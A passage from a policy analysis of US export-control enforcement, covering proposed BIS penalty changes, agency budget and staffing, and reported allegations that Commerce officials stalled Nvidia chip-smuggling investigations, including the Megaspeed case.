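The higher fixed amount would mainly affect violations involving cheap goods. The maximum penalty for Coastal's 18 violations is now about $6.7 million. Self's bill would raise it to $21.6 million, or 54 times the value of the brushes.

BIS suspended Coastal's much smaller penalty, so a high maximum does not always lead to a ruinous fine. But the maximum also affects settlement talks. A small manufacturer that could owe $21.6 million if it loses has a strong reason to accept whatever BIS offers, even if it has a good defence. This risk extends beyond a few companies, since Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) describes the case as part of a trend of enforcement against smaller, specialised firms.

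Congress could avoid most of this by raising the multiple and leaving the fixed amount unchanged. The maximum for a $10 million server shipment would still double, while the maximum for a $50,000 part would stay at about $374,000.

Another option is to make companies spend part of the fine on compliance. In the $200 million arms settlement, the State Department suspended half of the penalty on condition that the company spend that money on compliance. The company also had to work with an outside compliance officer for at least two years. This approach would suit a small exporter that broke the rules through ignorance, because the money would go towards preventing another mistake.

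### Clearer guidance

Some violations would be cheaper to prevent than to punish. BIS fined one company $1 million after it used the wrong method to value the American parts in its foreign-made goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalties Issued for Export Violations*. The EAR covered those goods if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of their value, and the company wrongly concluded that its goods were below that limit. BIS also made allegations about the company's pricing, so the case may not have been purely a mistake. Edwards (2026) reports in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* that BIS is still pursuing technical problems like this and poor record-keeping.

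Carlson (2025) writes in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* that BIS has also relied more on the EAR's broad definition of knowledge, which decided the Cadence settlement. This is a sensible way to catch sellers who avoid asking questions. But an honest reseller needs to know how many warning signs make diversion highly probable, and a larger fine makes a wrong guess more expensive.

The government has meanwhile been giving exporters less help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), published by CSIS on 9 November, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. The article, by experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia, proposes four steps to keep the burden of compliance manageable. A week later, BIS released its rule on rented computing and the five extra countries. Some of the changes were not generally expected, according to Morrison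 Foerster, and exporters had three days before they took effect.

Matthew Axelrod, who led export enforcement under Biden, said that BIS "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone" and needed companies to invest in compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. Larger fines give companies a reason to invest, but companies also need BIS to explain what it expects. A bigger budget does little to help a compliance officer at a small firm who can't get an answer to a question about a customer in Kuala Lumpur.

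Guidance would not stop anyone who relabels Nvidia servers as adapter modules, but it could make them easier to punish. A seller who has received a specific written warning about a type of customer or shipping route will find it much harder to claim ignorance. BIS could send those warnings to every large server reseller immediately, without waiting for Congress.

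## Whether cases are pursued

BIS can fine a smuggler, or hand the case to prosecutors, only if its agents can finish an investigation. Peters told Congress in February that he had too few people for the job. Since November 2026, current and former officials have told reporters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials held up investigations into Nvidia chips. Both accounts could be true. More money would help with a shortage of agents, but new agents would achieve little on cases their superiors won't let them pursue.

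### Budget and staff

The administration asked Congress to increase BIS's budget by 77% for fiscal year 2026, with most of the money going to export enforcement. The House agreed but the Senate accepted only 23%, according to Huizenga's opening remarks, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published. Peters wrote that the President's budget would have raised Export Enforcement's own funding by 123%.

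Huizenga gave only percentages, but a later budget request implies the amounts. In July, Kessler asked for an extra $215 million for fiscal year 2027, which would bring BIS's budget to $450 million, according to Legis1. BIS therefore had about $235 million in 2026, and about $191 million before the 23% increase.

| BIS budget | Change from the year before | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | | $191 million |
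| Fiscal 2026, as the administration requested | 77% | $338 million |
| Fiscal 2026, as the Senate accepted | 23% | $235 million |
| Fiscal 2027, as Kessler requested | 91% | $450 million |

BIS got about $44 million of the extra $147 million it wanted for 2026, or 30%. Export Enforcement had $87 million in 2025 and would have had about $194 million under the President's budget. Even with all of the actual increase, it would have had only about $131 million. Peters therefore had good reason to complain about resources.

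The new money can't have had much effect on the cases announced by December. Congress approved it only shortly before the February hearing, and new agents need background checks and months of training before they can run an investigation. In July, Kessler still called his enforcement unit "overburdened".

Kessler said the 2027 increase would let him hire more than 300 enforcement officers. Spending the whole $215 million on 300 people would come to about $717,000 per person a year, so much of the money must be for other things. Peters had listed data analysis, international partnerships and training as priorities alongside hiring.

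Peters described his staff as "small compared to our mission", but his written testimony gave no headcount, hiring target or number of departures. Those figures matter because hiring can hide the loss of experienced agents. If BIS hired 300 officers but lost 100 experienced agents, it would gain 200 people but might become worse at complicated smuggling cases for a few years. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick, which gives some reason to worry about departures.

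### Whether enforcement pays for itself

Peters told the House that BIS "generates far more in fines, forfeiture, and restitution than it costs". His written testimony gives $278 million in revenue against $87 million in funding, which works out to about $3.20 in revenue per dollar of funding. A news account of his oral remarks gave a cost of about $191 million, which would lower the ratio to about $1.46.

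The larger figure, $191 million, was probably the budget of the whole bureau, not just Export Enforcement. But $278 million minus $87 million is also $191 million, so Peters may have been talking about the surplus and the reporter may have misunderstood. With either cost figure, the government collected more than it spent on BIS.

The comparison still makes BIS look better than it should. About $170 million of the revenue came from criminal cases, and the $87 million doesn't include the cost of the FBI agents, prosecutors and courts that worked on them. Cadence's civil and criminal penalties made up about half of the $278 million. BIS also doesn't keep the money. Civil penalties go to the Treasury and restitution goes to victims, so BIS can hire new agents after a record year only if Congress votes to fund them.

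Revenue is also a poor measure of how much smuggling BIS prevents. Suppose agents learn that a reseller is about to send $10 million worth of servers to China. If they stop the shipment with a phone call, the government collects nothing, but the chips stay out of China. That is much better for national security than discovering the shipment a year later and imposing the maximum fine, which would bring in $20 million but leave the chips with the Chinese buyer.

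An official who wanted to maximise revenue from fines would spend more time on companies like Applied Materials than on front companies with empty bank accounts, even if the front companies moved more AI chips. Revenue would also fall if companies started obeying the rules. Export Enforcement could still be worth far more than $87 million in a year when it collects no fines, if its work keeps even a few large clusters of Blackwell chips out of Chinese military laboratories.

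### The allegation that "cases died inside Commerce"

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026) reports the most serious allegation of interference. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt last year", according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). A former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce" and that staff were "not empowered" to enforce the law fully.

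Current and former Commerce employees alleged to CBS that Lutnick and Kessler had held up inquiries into foreign companies suspected of reselling chips to China, according to Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026). One source said "50 or 60 investigations" were "macheted down" after meetings with Jensen Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Teter reportedly spoke with Kessler several times a day. Investigators responded by passing leads directly to the FBI, including some that involved billions of dollars' worth of chips.

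Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). BIS and Nvidia had answered similar claims about the Megaspeed case in November. A BIS spokesman said that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported both replies and that Kessler did not answer reporters' questions.

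The general claim of interference is better supported than the number, which came from one unnamed person. Fifty or sixty stalled investigations would be a lot for an agency that completed 53 administrative cases in total in fiscal 2025. But an "investigation" could be anything from a single tip to a case nearly ready for prosecutors, and agents routinely drop unproductive leads. The source may also have meant that officials reduced the scope of some investigations without closing them.

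Some chip cases proceeded in 2025, including the one in Texas, so there was no complete halt. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice Departments claimed an "extremely strong track record" against smugglers. But officials could still have allowed cases against small American resellers while delaying inquiries into large foreign customers.

BIS agents opened the Super Micro case before the FBI took it up. The FBI's involvement could have been ordinary cooperation or the result of an attempt to get around a superior. The two agencies often work together, as they did in Texas, but it would be more unusual for BIS agents to send leads to the FBI without telling their own managers.

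Even if CBS's sources are right, most of the stalled cases could probably still go ahead. Under the five-year limit, the government could charge someone over a June 2024 shipment until June 2029, even after two years of inactivity. But evidence is lost during delays as smugglers replace their phones, companies dissolve and servers are moved again. The ten-year limit Peters wanted would give the government more time to bring charges but wouldn't prevent that loss.

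### Nvidia's contacts with officials about Megaspeed

The Megaspeed investigation is the only allegedly obstructed one that officials have described publicly. The joint statement, published by the Department of Justice (2026), gives the government's account. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

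The two departments did not mention Nvidia's contacts with officials, which The New York Times had reported about a week earlier. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces much of the Times report, which relied on current and former officials and others familiar with the matter. Teter emailed the BIS agents to ask about the investigation and said Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. It isn't unusual for agents to speak with a company's lawyers, but these agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their superior's name. Some thought Kessler had broken government procedure and might have tainted the case.

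The agents turned down a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler instructed them to keep following the rules strictly in the case, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc dates Teter's email to August 2025.

Kessler's reply does not show whether he had invited the contact. Mollman (2026) reports in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* that a Commerce official later said Kessler had not explicitly authorized it beforehand. It is still possible that Teter told Kessler he planned to write and Kessler did not object.

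YAC News, citing a report carried by Yahoo Finance, says that weeks after Teter called Kessler in 2025, someone in the Commerce Department told the agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. It says the agents were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The department has not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or under what authority.

The instruction meant that a political appointee could decide when agents asked Nvidia for records they needed. There could be a legitimate reason for this, since a single point of contact can prevent leaks and stop a company from getting different answers from different officials. As YAC News notes, the order of events does not prove that Teter's call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision in the case.

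According to the Times's sources, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its investigation, and officials transferred the case quickly to protect it from accusations of undue influence. If so, Nvidia's contact may have caused the transfer, but officials were trying to save the investigation, whereas headlines about Commerce "halting" it suggest that Nvidia got it stopped. Prosecutors unsealed their first charges connected with Megaspeed in December 2026.

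The case may still have slowed. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Commerce can't be blamed entirely for any lack of help, because the Justice Department was taking over the case around then.

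Teter told two House committees in December that he contacted BIS because he had learned that Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang, and he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could help. A supplier's lawyer might well react that way. Agents would also understandably be reluctant to tell him, since they were investigating how one of Nvidia's large customers had used its chips.

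### The delay in restricting Megaspeed

BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Mollman reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense Departments had urged Commerce for months to add it. Public Trust Tracker quotes Bessent as saying "Commerce has the pen", and President Trump as saying of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

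Bessent's statement is stronger evidence of direction by senior officials than anything in the Teter emails, because a cabinet member made the accusation publicly and about a decision with a known date. Bessent may have wanted to shift blame from his own department, but Trump did not rule out a delay while defending Lutnick.

Under the EAR, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides by majority vote whether to list a company. If Treasury, State and Defense all supported the listing, they might have had a majority, so investigators should ask whether Commerce, which chairs the committee, ever allowed a vote.

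Agents sometimes hold off on listing a suspect to avoid alerting it. That could explain a delay before June 2025, but Megaspeed knew about the investigation once agents interviewed its chief executive. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that BIS should have listed the company as soon as the investigation began. His view probably goes too far, since an early listing would have warned Megaspeed before the inspection, but it is hard to find a similar reason for waiting another 17 months.

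The trade truce with China explains part of the delay. By July 2026, the Entity List had not changed in eight months, Legis1 reported, and critics in both parties thought enforcement had come second to diplomacy with Beijing. If the Megaspeed delay was part of a general freeze, it was a policy decision about China and not necessarily a favour to Nvidia. But the freeze started around November 2025, so it does not explain the first five months or so after the inspection.

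The delay may have mattered, because Blackwell chips were still reaching Megaspeed in November 2025, months after Nvidia cut it off. A listing that summer would have warned every server maker and broker and made it much harder for them to argue that a sale to Megaspeed was lawful.

### Peters and the dates of the alleged interference

Peters was still a nominee when BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, so he was not yet head of Export Enforcement when the investigation began or when the inspection took place. He had been in the job for only months when he testified in February 2026. The alleged interference took place during 2025, so some of it happened before he arrived and some may have happened while he was in charge.

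The published accounts of the emails and the stalled investigations focus on Lutnick and Kessler and contain no accusation that Peters blocked a case. But Kessler was Peters's superior, and Peters led the office the agents worked for. If dozens of chip investigations did stall the year before, he should have heard about it soon after he took over.

In February he told the subcommittee that, under Trump and Lutnick, BIS was "stepping up enforcement actions in all areas". His written testimony did not mention interference. He may not have known about it or may have believed it had ended. He also could not have discussed open investigations at a public hearing, and few political appointees would accuse their superiors while asking for a larger budget.

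His testimony therefore neither contradicts nor supports the allegations. If Congress questions him again, it should ask how many chip investigations were inactive when he took office, whether he restarted any, and whether anyone told him not to.

### The congressional inquiries

Two Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick on 19 November. According to Mollman, they asked whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about evidence, targets or possible enforcement in the Megaspeed case. They also asked when and why the case moved to the Justice Department, whether officials had raised concerns about Kessler, and whether Lutnick had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia.

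Republicans have also pressed for answers. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, who chair two House committees, focused more on Nvidia. After the release of Teter's testimony on 7 December, they said there were "real questions" about whether the company had basic systems for complying with export controls. Teter had testified that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to list Megaspeed or discouraged it from doing so.

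Lutnick's appearance took weeks to arrange. In November he agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. He backed out on 1 December. In response, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, ordered the Commerce Department to keep all records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and summoned Kessler to testify. Lutnick then asked for a transcribed interview instead of a public hearing. Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, said he should testify publicly under oath or "immediately resign", according to Hilden's *Knives out as GOP senator demands Trump official 'immediately resign'*.

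The committee eventually settled on 17 December for Lutnick's appearance. It also authorised a subpoena in case he failed to attend, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). That article calls the session a hearing, but *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day earlier, describes it as a sworn, transcribed interview. The public could watch a hearing live, but would have to wait for the committee to release the transcript of an interview.

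The White House told Newsweek that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in Lutnick. Lutnick will probably have a harder time with Congress from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and can issue subpoenas without Republican support. Chris Van Hollen, the Democrat in line to lead the Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department.

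Withholding money could weaken enforcement further if it reduced the number of agents. Congress could avoid this by protecting Export Enforcement's budget and cutting elsewhere in the department. Some lawmakers have instead suggested removing Lutnick's authority over export controls, which would address the alleged interference more directly.

### Records that would confirm or refute the allegations

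Government records would help Congress assess the allegations more than sworn denials from Lutnick and Kessler or repeated claims from unnamed officials, which would add little.

| Allegation | Record to check | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials stalled 50 or 60 investigations | BIS case files for 2024 to 2026 | Cases stopped after instructions from Lutnick's or Kessler's office | Agents closed them for lack of evidence |
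| Nvidia influenced the decisions | Emails, calendars and phone records of Kessler, Lutnick and Teter | Officials closed or narrowed cases soon after discussing them with Nvidia | The contacts concerned other matters, or the decisions came first |
| Kessler controlled agents' contact with Nvidia | The original instruction and the agents' later requests | He refused or delayed requests for evidence | He approved them promptly |
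| Agents took cases to the FBI to get around their superiors | Referral records at BIS and the FBI | Agents shared leads after managers had blocked them | Managers approved the referrals |
| Commerce blocked the listing of Megaspeed | Proposals and votes of the Entity List committee | Other departments proposed a listing and Commerce refused a vote | No department made a formal proposal |

The case files could also help distinguish interference from a staff shortage. Suppose 60% of the Nvidia investigations open at the start of 2025 had no activity for six months, compared with 20% of investigations into other goods. A general shortage of agents would not easily explain that difference, because many of the same people work on both. If the proportions were similar, Peters's explanation would look much stronger. Chip cases may be slower because they often depend on foreign governments, so the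 comparison would have to allow for that.

Staffing records would provide a second check on why cases stopped. A lack of people was probably the cause if cases stopped when agents left and restarted when BIS replaced them, but probably not if a fully staffed team stopped work the day after a call from Kessler's office.

Scott's order to keep records covers Nvidia and Megaspeed, so it should preserve most of the evidence about the alleged interference. It does not clearly cover the files on other goods that someone would need to make a comparison. Prosecutors will want to keep some of the Megaspeed evidence secret until the Super Micro case ends, in 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, the Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the department, could examine the files and publish the totals without identifying suspects.
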